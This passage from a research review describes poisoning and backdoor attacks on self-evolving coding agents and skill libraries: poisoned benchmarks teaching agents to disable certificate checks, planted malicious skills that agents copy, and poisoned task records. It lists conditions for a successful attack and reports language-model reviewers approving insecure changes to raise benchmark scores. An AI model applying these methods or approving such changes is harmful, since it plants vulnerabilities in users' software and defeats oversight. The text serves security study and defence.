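Burbano and colleagues then used Acero, an automated tool that looks for dangerous driving situations, on two poisoned controllers. In 30 runs on each, it found one crash for one controller and none for the other. At each step, Acero chose the action that brought the cars closest to a collision, while the attack first had to let the gap grow. A ten-minute tank trial under steady conditions would be even less likely to include the oscillation that triggers an attack. Evaluators could test each finalist with oscillations at many frequencies, although nobody has tried this on evolved controllers.

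As one defence, Burbano and colleagues propose designing the controller for every record within a small distance of the stored one. For one type of linear controller, they prove that this keeps amplification at every frequency below a chosen level. The guarantee holds only if the attacker changed no recorded value by more than an amount fixed in advance. Large changes, such as the eigenvalue shift, would normally exceed that amount.

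## Experiments: poisoned benchmarks in self-modifying coding agents

None of the controllers in those proofs came from a system that evolves. The closest controlled test of objective poisoning in an evolving system is a September 2026 study by Roesner and Kohno. They gave self-modifying coding agents a tampered benchmark (a set of automatically scored test tasks). The agents rewrote their own tools and instructions to pass it, and many of the resulting agents wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks.

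### Thompson's compiler

The study takes its title from "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture. Thompson explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source text into machine code. The attack works because a compiler is itself a program, and an existing compiler has to compile each new version.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
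2. A second change makes the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result and restores the original source.

The source of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to the login program. Anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source gets another compromised compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates the same kind of attack with strip, a small utility that removes unneeded data from compiled programs. Because strip works on compiled files, a compromised copy can infect programs written in many languages. The infection survived a rebuild of a real Linux distribution.

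A self-modifying coding agent also produces its own successors. Thompson's attacker had to alter the compiler itself, but Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker could corrupt a line of agents without directly altering any of them.

### Three agents that rewrite themselves

In all three systems in the study, the language model stays fixed and the search changes only the harness around it, which includes the agent's prompts and tools.

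The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, runs an agent from its archive on coding tasks and records what it did. A diagnosis step reads the record and proposes one improvement in words. The agent then writes the code for that improvement, and the new version enters the archive with its score. The diagnosis step uses a fixed prompt to seek improvements in general coding abilities rather than fixes to particular tasks.

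Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a simpler loop called SICA. The best agent so far always writes the next version. "Best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

where cost and time are per problem, and U is halved if the agent runs out of time. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of problems solved on a 50-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to as much as 53%. Along the way, the agent wrote itself a tool for finding definitions in Python code. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that it did so because most of their test projects were in Python. That adaptation was useful, but a poisoned benchmark exploits the same tendency to fit the tests.

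The third system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. It combines a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites agents, in one editable program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, Hyperagents raised its score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%.

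In Roesner and Kohno's threat model, the attacker supplies the benchmark, including its scoring, but cannot alter the starting agent, its harness or the language model. The attacker could publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent often write a particular vulnerability into their solutions to neutral tasks, which neither need it nor hint at it.

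### A benchmark that only insecure code can pass

The main experiment concerned HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web connections. A server proves its identity with a certificate, normally signed by a trusted authority. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so Python's standard library refuses to connect to a server that uses one unless the programmer turns off the check or tells the program to trust that certificate. Turning off the check can be reasonable for a company's internal test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker who controls part of the network pose as the real server and read or change the traffic.

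In each of the poisoned benchmark's five tasks, the agent has to write a function that fetches data over HTTPS. All the test servers use self-signed certificates, so in this set-up a function passes only if it has certificate checking turned off. The task descriptions don't mention this, but the error messages from failed attempts point to the certificates. A clean version of the benchmark has the same tasks but uses servers with trusted certificates.

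The scoring code rewards only fetching the right data and has no rule that favours insecure programs. This looks like a sensible objective, just as the rule that held the tank at 80 cm looked harmless because it contained the number 50. Roesner and Kohno had hoped to use stealthier tasks that included vulnerable code without requiring the agent to use it, but in preliminary experiments the most effective benchmarks forced the agent to use it.

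### Results by system and model

After each evolution, Roesner and Kohno gave an evolved agent ten neutral tasks involving ordinary public addresses with valid certificates. The agent solved each task three times, for 30 solutions per run.

| System | Model | Benchmark | Runs | Insecure solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | Poisoned | 2 | 30 of 30 |
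| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | Poisoned | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Poisoned | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b | Clean | 2 each | 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | Poisoned | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Poisoned | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | Clean | 2 | 0 of 30 |
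| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Poisoned | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clean | 2 | 0 of 30 |

The runs in the first four rows used a modified prompt. With its original prompt, the Darwin Gödel Machine proposed only general improvements, such as better file editing, and never a tool that writes code for a particular kind of task. Roesner and Kohno therefore removed the instructions that discouraged task-specific changes and encouraged the system to build tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who supplies only a benchmark could not change the prompt. The successful runs show that a similar system with a different prompt would be vulnerable, but not that the published one is.

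Even with the new prompt, the attack worked with only one of three models. Within 12 generations, Qwen built tools that produced code for HTTPS requests with the certificate check turned off, and it used them in nearly every neutral solution. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss built a tool that was unsafe by default but never used it. It kept writing its own safe code and continued to fail some of the poisoned tasks. Sonnet 4.5 built one tool that searched for missing certificates and another that turned the check off only on request.

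SICA and Hyperagents needed no such change. They adapted by adding written instructions to the agent's prompt instead of building tools, and the harmful instruction appeared within three generations in every poisoned run for which Roesner and Kohno give the timing. Some of these instructions were conditional. One told the agent to turn off the check when handling self-signed certificates. This is defensible advice, and a reviewer who read only the instruction could have judged it acceptable. But Qwen also turned off the check for sites with valid certificates, and in one solution gave self-signed certificates as the reason. In SICA, Sonnet 4.5 treated a similar "when needed" condition as always met.

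The contaminated agents also wrote insecure code when HTTPS was a minor part of the job. Roesner and Kohno gave the agents five larger tasks, such as installing a software package, looking up a city's coordinates and fetching a user's picture. Across the seven contaminated agents, 101 of 105 solutions were insecure when the task description mentioned HTTPS, and 92 of 105 were insecure when HTTPS appeared only in the web address. The starting agents wrote no insecure solutions to these tasks. The insecure programs still completed the tasks, so functional tests would not have exposed them.

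### Attacks that did not spread

The certificate-checking vulnerability was the best of five that Roesner and Kohno first considered. To avoid running a full evolution for each, they tested the steps separately on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine. They checked whether the starting agent wrote the vulnerability on poisoned tasks but not on clean ones, whether the diagnosis then proposed a tool containing it, and whether the agent built that tool as proposed.

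Three of the five failed these tests with both models. One benchmark encouraged agents to evaluate formulas with a Python function that can run arbitrary code. The agents copied the function into their solutions, but the diagnosis specified a safe evaluator instead. The other two failures were missing access checks and unsafe handling of web redirects. For the certificate check, about a quarter of the proposals contained the vulnerability, and most of those led to a vulnerable tool.

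The fifth vulnerability was a backdoor in the stricter sense, returning every stored record, including secret ones, if a request contained a certain keyword. When the benchmark included this code but didn't test for it, none of the evolved agents wrote it on neutral tasks. When the tests required it, Qwen on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine wrote it in 12 of 30 solutions after one run and in none after the other. SICA and Hyperagents recognised why they were failing but never turned the keyword into a general instruction.

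The models seem to have treated the keyword as a quirk of the tasks they were given, but they readily applied the familiar practice of turning off certificate checks to other tasks. A hidden date branch like the one in the tank example would be more like the keyword than like the disabled check. This evidence suggests that an attacker who controls only the benchmark would find it harder to teach a coding agent a custom trigger than a common bad practice.

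### Token checks and configuration files

Roesner and Kohno then repeated the attack with a different vulnerability, in which a server accepts JSON Web Tokens without verifying their signatures. A JSON Web Token is a small signed message that a server can use, for example, to recognise a logged-in user. If the server doesn't verify the signature, anyone can forge a token. The poisoned benchmark gave the agents the wrong verification keys, so a program could read the tokens only by skipping the check. The 16 neutral tasks, which each agent solved three times, had the correct keys.

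| System | Model | Before evolution | After poisoned evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 48 | 35 of 48 |

Each figure comes from a single run. The results are weaker than those for certificates because the agents learned narrower rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool, for instance, skipped verification when a task used words like "read" but ran it when the task used words like "verify".

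A third benchmark encouraged an unsafe way of loading YAML, a common format for configuration files. On neutral tasks, the modified Darwin Gödel Machine used the most dangerous loading function in all 30 solutions. SICA used a less dangerous but still risky function in 9 of 30 solutions, and Hyperagents did so in 23 of 30. Certificate checking has no intermediate option like this, which may be why its results were so extreme.

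### Further evolution as a cure

A contaminated compiler stays contaminated when it is recompiled from clean source. Roesner and Kohno tested whether a contaminated agent also stays contaminated through further training. They took one such agent from each system and continued its evolution on four different benchmarks, which added about ten generations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, four for SICA and five for Hyperagents. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were insecure afterwards.

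| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt (Qwen) | SICA (Qwen) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks matched to the poison that penalise it | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no real effect because code that ignores certificates also works with servers that have valid ones. Insecure agents lost no points, so there was no selection pressure against the harmful tool or instruction.

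The failure of the security benchmark is more surprising, since one task added to it did test certificate checking. Like the rest of the benchmark, that task gave no hint that security mattered. It asked for a function to fetch data from an address supplied later, and never mentioned HTTPS. Without that cue, the agents often did not apply their bad habit, and they passed about half the time by chance. The habit therefore lowered their scores only slightly, and it returned on tasks that did mention HTTPS.

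Only the fourth benchmark worked, and Roesner and Kohno had designed it with full knowledge of the poison. Even with it, the agents' results differed more than the table shows. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA rewrote it to verify certificates by default and turn the check off only for tasks that explicitly involve self-signed ones, so part of the instruction remained in the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the old one and still used it sometimes.

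Unlike Thompson's compiler, which actively puts the backdoor back, the agents only inherit text or code that nothing selects against. An operator who finds it can delete it, provided the poisoned benchmark is no longer in use. An operator who discovers only that a benchmark was poisoned could go back to an agent from before that benchmark was introduced. The signed records proposed earlier would help the operator find every affected agent, though Roesner and Kohno did not test such records.

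Reusing agents could also spread contamination further than these tests measured. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues evolved agents to review papers and design rewards for robots, then transferred them to grading mathematics. Within 50 rounds, the transferred agents produced graders that scored 0.63, while a new agent made no progress in the typical run. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Operators therefore have good reason to reuse a meta agent, but any harmful instructions in its code would be transferred too.

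### Reviewers that saw the change and approved it

SICA has a committee of three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, that examines every proposed change before the agent adopts it, but the committee let the certificate instruction through. In the runs with Qwen, all three reviewers supported turning the certificate check off in every case because it improved the benchmark score. Their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent noticed that the instruction was a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a narrower version. The committee only asked for simpler guidance, and the harmful instruction remained in the final agent.

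Roesner and Kohno next added a fourth reviewer, using Qwen, and instructed it to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the change, writing that the exception applied only to test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail its grading. About half of the neutral solutions were then insecure. In the second generation, the reviewer rejected the proposal on the grounds that it traded security for a better score, and all the neutral solutions were then secure.

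The refusal was less sound than this result suggests, because the reviewer told the agent to try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one. A program that follows this rule literally has little protection, since it rejects an impostor's certificate on the first attempt and accepts it on the second. The neutral tests used genuine servers, and the measured solutions happened to be safe, but the reviewer should have rejected the fallback too.

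The reviewers failed in part because they treated the benchmark score as a reason to approve. Roesner and Kohno suggest a security veto that does not depend on the score and that the harness enforces mechanically. A conventional code scanner could do part of this job, since code that turns off certificate checks is easy to recognise. It would be less useful against a vulnerability caused by a missing check or an instruction in ordinary English.

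Security cues in the tasks gave uneven protection. Roesner and Kohno tested each contaminated agent on tasks whose functions had names such as "secure_fetch" and "verify_request". The agents wrote safe code in all the token tasks with such names. For certificate checks, the result depended on the agent and model, and a contaminated Hyperagents agent still reliably turned the check off in a function called "secure_fetch".

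The Darwin Gödel Machine's original prompt was the most effective obstacle to poisoning in the study. Its designers wrote it partly to keep agents from specialising too much in the benchmark, not as a security measure, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who designs tasks around it. Defenders can also add trusted tests to any benchmark from an outside source, although the persistence results suggest that a general security test can miss a specific poison.

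### Conditions for success

From the attacks that worked and those that failed, Roesner and Kohno drew up a list of properties that they consider sufficient. Five concern the vulnerability, the benchmark and the model:

- The tasks reward the vulnerability or can't be passed without it, ideally for a reason that looks legitimate, and the error messages show the agent what to change.
- The vulnerability has no visible effect on ordinary tasks, so later tests do not penalise it.
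- The tasks give few clues about when the vulnerability is needed, which encourages the agent to apply it everywhere.
- The vulnerable code is a common pattern that the model already knows how to write.
- The model writes the secure version by default. Otherwise it would pass the poisoned tasks at once and have no reason to change.

The last property means that the attack depends partly on the model being well-behaved. An agent that starts with good habits fails the benchmark, and the search then favours changes that bypass those habits.

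Two more properties concern the harness, whose instructions for self-improvement neither discourage benchmark-specific changes nor mention security. Roesner and Kohno do not claim that any of these properties is necessary. Calling them sufficient is also a little strong, because the certificate benchmark failed with two of the three models on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, and the list does not fully explain why. The list still had some practical value for Roesner and Kohno, who gave it to Claude Code, a coding agent, which used it to suggest further vulnerabilities, including the token and YAML attacks.

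### Few runs and concentrated poison

The 30 solutions in each run came from one evolved agent, so they measure how consistently that agent behaves. The number of evolutions matters more for estimating how often the attack works. On the two unmodified systems, the certificate attack succeeded in all five poisoned runs and in none of the four clean ones. The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the researchers could read the harmful instructions in the agents' own prompts. Each persistence result comes from one continuation of one agent, so small differences in that table mean little.

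The study also can't separate the effects of the model and the harness. Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that completed the certificate test on all three systems. Weaker models could not run Hyperagents. Sonnet 4.5 resisted on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine but not on the other two systems, so the harness evidently matters. But the harnesses differ in their prompts, in whether they evolve tools or instructions, and in how they choose parents. Sonnet 4.5 was among the leading models in late 2025. Stronger models have been released since, but the study did not test them as evolving agents.

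Other designs remain untested. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues argue that an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve. Judging agents by their descendants would probably not help against poisoning if the same benchmark scored the descendants too.

Every task in the poisoned benchmarks contained the poison, which gave the agents a strong and consistent signal. An attack that altered only a few tasks in a large public benchmark would be harder to notice but might have no effect, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether it would work.

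*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) gives a partial answer for a related kind of agent, one that turns its experience of past tasks into written skills. The attack, BadEvolve, added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones. Each poisoned task contained an instruction to behave in a certain way when a trigger was present. In one set of tests, the trigger was a reference in a table's caption, and the agent was told to add an extra line to its answer when it saw one. The attack was meant to make the agent write this rule into its own skills and follow it later, when the instruction was gone.

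With one victim model, the unwanted behaviour appeared in an average of 79.6% of triggered test tasks across four systems and three sets of tasks. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by only 1.1 percentage points. The attack generally grew stronger as the number of poisoned tasks rose from 1 to 40. So the poison can work when it makes up about a third of the tasks, but these results give little evidence about the effect of a handful of bad tasks among thousands.

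BadEvolve also succeeded with custom triggers, which had mostly failed in the earlier study. The attacker stated the rule openly in the tasks and improved the wording over five rounds by running a copy of the victim's system. Lin and colleagues found that a rule could fail to enter the skills, enter a skill that the agent never loaded, or be loaded and ignored. The unused tool that gpt-oss built had failed much like a skill that is never loaded. Two simpler attacks that did not diagnose these failures averaged 37.6% and 27.8%. The study did not test defences.

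As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of Roesner and Kohno's experiment or a reply to it. BadEvolve is not a replication because its agents evolve skills rather than their own code. The November revision of *Hyperagents* does not cite the attack, but it warns that agents may exploit weaknesses in their evaluation, and that keeping the final test tasks secret does not stop agents from gaming the training tasks.

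### From coding agents to a tank

No one has run this experiment on an evolved physical controller. *Hyperagents* comes closest, because some of its agents write the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. A poisoned benchmark could affect the robot through those reward functions, but Roesner and Kohno tested only coding tasks.

But the conditions they describe can occur in a plant. Suppose the tank has a switch at 90 cm that signals the controller to shut the inlet. An attacker alters the evaluator so that the simulated switch is stuck on in every trial. A candidate that shuts the inlet in response supplies no water, so the level falls by 2 cm a minute and the ten-minute trial ends with a fitness of about −6,000. A candidate that ignores the switch can hold the level at 50 cm and score 0. Selection would favour the second candidate even with no language model to overgeneralise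 from the tests, so the listed properties that concern the model's tendencies would not matter.

Repairing the simulated switch would not reverse the change. In normal trials the water never reaches 90 cm, so a program that ignores the switch scores as well as one that obeys it, just as the insecure agents did on the clean benchmark. To select against programs that ignore the switch, the evaluator would need trials that start near the rim with a working switch and penalise any inflow while the switch is on.

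## Experiments: malicious code that agents copy into their own libraries

Roesner and Kohno's attacker corrupted the tests but not the agents' stored code. An attacker can also plant a few harmful programs in an agent's library and wait for the agent to imitate them. The agent then writes the next harmful file itself and saves it where it will find it in later tasks. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and whether it continues after someone removes the planted files.

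### How a skill library grows

A skill library is a store of small programs that a coding agent reuses from task to task. The library in this experiment follows the one in Voyager, an earlier agent that taught itself to play Minecraft.

1. The agent's search tool compares the task with the description of every stored skill and retrieves the five closest.
2. The agent reads their code and writes a new skill modelled on it.
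3. It runs the new skill.
4. It stores the new skill, which later searches can retrieve.

Many agents can also run a retrieved skill directly, which is how the malicious skills that auditors found in public marketplaces do harm. Wu and colleagues ruled this out by showing retrieved skills to the agent only as text, so a planted skill could do harm only if the agent copied from it.

The loop resembles code-evolving search, except that this agent stored every skill it wrote, whatever its quality. The experiment therefore measures copying without selection.

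### Eight planted skills

Wu and colleagues added eight malicious skills to a library that began with 232 harmless software-engineering skills. Each malicious skill combined a useful helper, such as a program that runs a project's tests, with harmful code, called the payload. A wrapper made the payload look like standard supporting code that every tool had to include. The payload in the main test sent fake passwords to a server on the same machine.

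Six models each worked on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had to write a reusable tool for each task. The attacker had planted eight malicious skills in each model's library. The models added a newly written malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, or 31 to 64 new files per model, and nearly all the copied payloads ran. Including the original eight, the libraries ended with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted.

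The infection rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(infected) = P(retrieved) × P(copied | retrieved).

The first was 78.4% for every model, because the search tool works the same way whichever model writes the code. The second ranged from 25.9% for GPT-OSS to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For DeepSeek, the product of the two is 0.784 × 0.533 = 41.8%.

As a control, the researchers removed the wrapper and the payload from the eight skills and counted how often the agents copied the harmless helper code that remained. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, described below, in which they withdrew the planted skills after the first round.

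| Model | Infected tasks | Copying in the control | Infection rate five rounds after removal, as a multiple of the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% | 0.02 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 37.3% | 11.8% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% | 1.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 2.0% | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% | 0.03 |

The attack and the control differ by 18 to 32 percentage points, too much to be explained by chance in any of the six models. All six are less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those.

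The wrapper accounts for most of the effect but is not essential. When the planted skills contained the payload without the wrapper, DeepSeek still copied it in 11.1% of tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from ordinary imitation, and their control supports this, since DeepSeek copied harmless helpers at about the same rate. But they tested the bare payload only on DeepSeek, the model that copied most in the control. A model like GPT-OSS, which hardly ever copied harmless helpers, would probably copy a bare payload less often.

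The choice of tasks also raised the rates, because the researchers selected the 153 tasks for descriptions that mentioned software tools and so matched the planted skills well. Over all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. Within the selected tasks, its rate was 84% for problems in the testing tool pytest and zero for those in the algebra package SymPy.

An attacker can improve the match by rewriting only the descriptions of the planted skills. This raised Qwen's copying rate to 86.7% across 15 tasks of one kind, the highest rate in the study. In the matching control, Qwen copied harmless code in 46.7% of the tasks, so the attack itself added 40 percentage points.

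The infection rate rose more slowly than the number of malicious skills planted. One skill infected 19.6% of DeepSeek's tasks, eight infected 41.8%, and sixteen infected 43.1%.

### After the planted files are gone

To test whether the malicious code would persist, Wu and colleagues removed the eight planted skills after the first round and had the agents repeat the tasks for five more rounds. Between rounds, newly written skills replaced a random half of the library.

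The infection survived in three of the six models. With Qwen, the share of infected tasks almost doubled, from about 35% to 68%, although the agent itself had written every malicious skill still in the library. Gemma's rate rose slightly, to 29.4%, and Devstral's held roughly steady. The rate fell by half with GPT-OSS and nearly to zero with MiniMax and DeepSeek.

DeepSeek recovered even though it had copied the planted skills most often. The code it wrote around the payload was so specific to the original tasks that the search never retrieved an infected skill in 765 later attempts. Qwen wrote general helpers that matched many tasks, so the search kept retrieving its infected skills.

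Wu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula from epidemiology:

ρ = c × q × φ.

Here c is the probability that the agent copies an infected skill once the search has retrieved it, q is the average number of tasks per round that retrieve the skill, and φ is the fraction of new skills that enter the next round's library. Their product ρ is the average number of infected skills that each infected skill adds to the next round's library. An infection dies out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if ρ is above 1.

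The formula shows why copying alone is not enough, but its predictions were poor. For Qwen it gives 0.442 × 18.25 × 0.910 = 7.3, while the measured infection rate grew by a factor of only 1.15 per round. The estimates for all six models were above 1, yet the infection rate rose in only two. One reason is that the researchers measured q by adding each infected skill on its own to the original library, whereas many skills in the evolving library competed for the same five places in each search.

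In an evolutionary archive, an infected program with a good score would remain available to copy, as Qwen's general helpers did. Nobody has run this test on an archive of controllers. In any system that copies from its own files, though, the operator has to find the copies as well as delete the attacker's submissions.

### Why checks on submitted files miss the copies

Most defences for shared code examine what outsiders submit. A list of forbidden names, for example, can block the planted skill but misses the agent's copy, which has a new name. Wu and colleagues' list, made from the names in their own planted skills, flagged none of the 275 infected skills that the agents wrote.

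Signatures on submitted files have the same limitation, because the copy is a different file from a different author. An automatic signer would sign the copy too.

Wu and colleagues state this as a theorem. A defence that inspects only the submitted files and the names of the skills an agent calls can lower P(retrieved) by keeping planted files out of the library, but it cannot change P(copied | retrieved) once a planted file has reached the model. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that lowering the second probability requires a defence that inspects more than those files and names.

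The theorem doesn't cover tools that read the agent's new code. These tools could catch the copies in principle, so their value depends on how well they recognise harmful code.

| Check | Planted skills flagged | Infected copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of known names | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit, a code scanner | 100% | 85% |
| Bandit, after a one-line change to the payload | 25% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 25% | 2% |
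| Prompt Guard, a detector of hidden instructions | 100% | 11% |

Bandit's good result depended on a single recognisable operation in the payload, which the attacker could replace. Bandit also flagged 19% of the harmless skills the agents wrote, and Prompt Guard flagged 43%. A scanner of this kind would probably do even worse in a plant. The tank program's hidden date branch contains only a comparison and a valve command, both of which a controller may legitimately need.

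The timing of a check also matters. In one test, a filter written for this particular payload kept every infected copy out of the library, but 49 payloads had already run, because the agent runs a new skill before storing it. Evolutionary search also runs programs before storing them, so a filter before storage can protect the archive, but protecting the computer that runs the programs requires isolating them during the trial.

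### A warning instruction and a signed quarantine

Wu and colleagues propose two defences. The first is a short warning in the agent's standing instructions that retrieved code may contain parts falsely presented as mandatory, and that the agent should write only what the task needs. With this warning, the infection rate was at most 1.8% in the main test and no payload ran. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one infected task out of 15.

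The warning's wording matters, because a general reminder to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 31%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the explicit refusal to copy. The warning also worked against five rewritten wrappers, none of which infected more than 1.3% of tasks. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimises a wrapper against the exact text of the warning. Because the warning describes the wrapper, its success is weaker evidence that it would stop a bare payload.

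No model completed significantly fewer tasks, but agents also copied harmless code less often. In the control, DeepSeek's copying fell from 13.7% to 2.0%. That drop could hold back a system that improves by reusing its own work, and completion rates on single tasks would not show it.

The second defence, a signed quarantine, divides the library into two parts. A trusted curator signs every skill in the searchable part and lists it in a log that the agent cannot edit. Everything the agent writes goes into the other part, whose contents the search never returns. Unlike a warning, this defence does not rely on the model following an instruction.

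Wu and colleagues prove that, under this arrangement, an infected skill that the agent writes has a negligible chance of being retrieved later, whatever the model or wrapper. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that the agent can't persuade the curator to sign its work, and that quarantined code doesn't leak back to the model through error messages or summaries. They did not test the quarantine in practice.

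The guarantee covers the spread of an infection but not the first one. If the curator mistakenly signs a planted skill, agents can keep copying it and running the payload, although the copies cannot infect anything else.

The quarantine has a severe drawback, because an agent that cannot retrieve its own skills can no longer improve by building on them. In an evolutionary search, no new candidate could become a parent, and the search would end after one generation. A curator could review skills and release the good ones, but the protection would then be only as reliable as the review. For the tank, a practical compromise might be to evolve each batch of programs in a separate, disposable archive and release only a few reviewed winners into the permanent one. An infection could still spread within a batch, but it would have to pass the review to reach the next.

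### Poisoned records that become skills

Some agents write skills from records of past tasks instead of imitating stored code. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) added poisoned records to two such systems, describing harmful actions as routine work, such as making a backup. On one system, a language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills the system wrote from them.

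Deleting the records afterwards left 80.0% of the attacks that worked through a derived skill in place. Ying and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the system selected a skill that failed their test for policy violations. They didn't measure actual damage, so the result is only indirect evidence of harm, and they used only one language model. Wu and colleagues point out that this infection doesn't copy itself from one skill to the next, so the experiment shows that it can survive a clean-up but not that it can spread over generations.

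An attacker may not need to supply the records. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026), the attacker was an ordinary user who could only submit tasks. These tasks led the agent to state and follow a conditional rule, which the system then wrote into a skill. The resulting backdoor worked in 45.6% of triggered test tasks on one system and 51.1% on another, and never appeared without the attack. A plant operator who lets many people submit test scenarios to a learning controller would be similarly exposed.

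Earlier attacks spread through messages, configuration files and written memories. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Lin and colleagues cite a worm called ClawWorm that passed from agent to agent with a success rate of 64.5% over 1,800 trials. ClawWorm spread across a population of agents, whereas the five-round test of EvoMAL followed an infection through successive versions of one library.

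### OpenClaw and Hermes

The survey also includes an experiment on two widely used open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, in their June 2026 versions. Both can remember past conversations and acquire new skills. In Hermes, a background process regularly reviews recent conversations and writes new skills as executable files, without asking the user. OpenClaw's learning plug-in stores data instead of code, and new skills require the user's approval.

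Lin and colleagues wrote 40 attacks, ten each against the integrity of the agent's behaviour, the confidentiality of its internal data, the availability of the service and the privacy of its users. They ran each one three times with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Some attacks were requests that a well-meaning user might make, such as one for a skill that would improve all the other skills. That request produced new skills, which triggered further reviews, and so on until the system slowed down.

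| Route | Outcome for the 40 attacks |
|---|---|
| Hermes, skills from the background review | all 40 persisted in all three runs |
| Hermes, skills installed through the scanned route | scanner blocked 1 and flagged 3 others in some runs |
| OpenClaw | all 40 waited for the user's approval |

Hermes has a security scanner, but by default it doesn't examine skills from the background review. The scanner's only block occurred on the separate installation route. The paper's abstract wrongly places that block on the evolution route, and its conclusion reports that the scanner blocks five of eight payloads, which also doesn't match the detailed results. Turning the scanner on for the background review would probably not have helped much, because it stopped so little where it did run.

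In these results, "persisted" means that Hermes saved the harmful skill, not that the skill later caused damage. OpenClaw saved nothing to disk without the user's consent, but the experiment did not test whether users would have refused. Roesner and Kohno's language-model reviewers approved harmful changes after reading them, and a busy person might do the same.

Lin and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the two designs for self-evolution. That is plausible, but the products differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Approval alone could explain OpenClaw's result, regardless of the form its memories take.

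### A grid of modules and stages

To organise the possible attacks, Lin and colleagues use a grid with five rows and five columns. The rows are the parts of an agent that can evolve:

- Brain, the language model's weights
- Cognitive Resource, its memories, prompts and other text
- Execution, its tools and skills
- Self-Design, the structure of the agent, including the code that changes it
- Collective, a population of agents that learn from each other

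The columns are the stages of one round of evolution, which correspond closely to the tank's loop.

| Stage | In a self-evolving agent | In the tank search |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | set the starting state and permissions | choose the first programs and the 50 cm target |
| Propose | generate possible changes | create variants |
| Evaluate | score them | run each variant and compute its fitness |
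| Commit | save the approved changes | store the winners in the archive |
| Serve | work for users and collect feedback | control the real tank |

A harmful program inserted in the archive belongs in the Execution row and the Commit column, and a target changed before the search starts belongs under Self-Design and Bootstrap. EvoMAL stays in the Execution row but passes through several columns, because a skill saved at Commit becomes the template for a later proposal. A defender can therefore use the grid as a checklist, asking of each cell who can write to it and what checks the result. Asking this about Hermes would have exposed the unscanned route.

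Lin and colleagues rate the severity of 17 of the 25 cells as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, and seven as high, meaning that the existing defences are insufficient. They consider only one cell partially defended. The ratings are their own judgement, based on their reading of other research, and they give no scoring method. The experiment tested whether 40 particular attacks persisted in two products. Its results show that some of these routes are open, but they can't be used to rank the cells.

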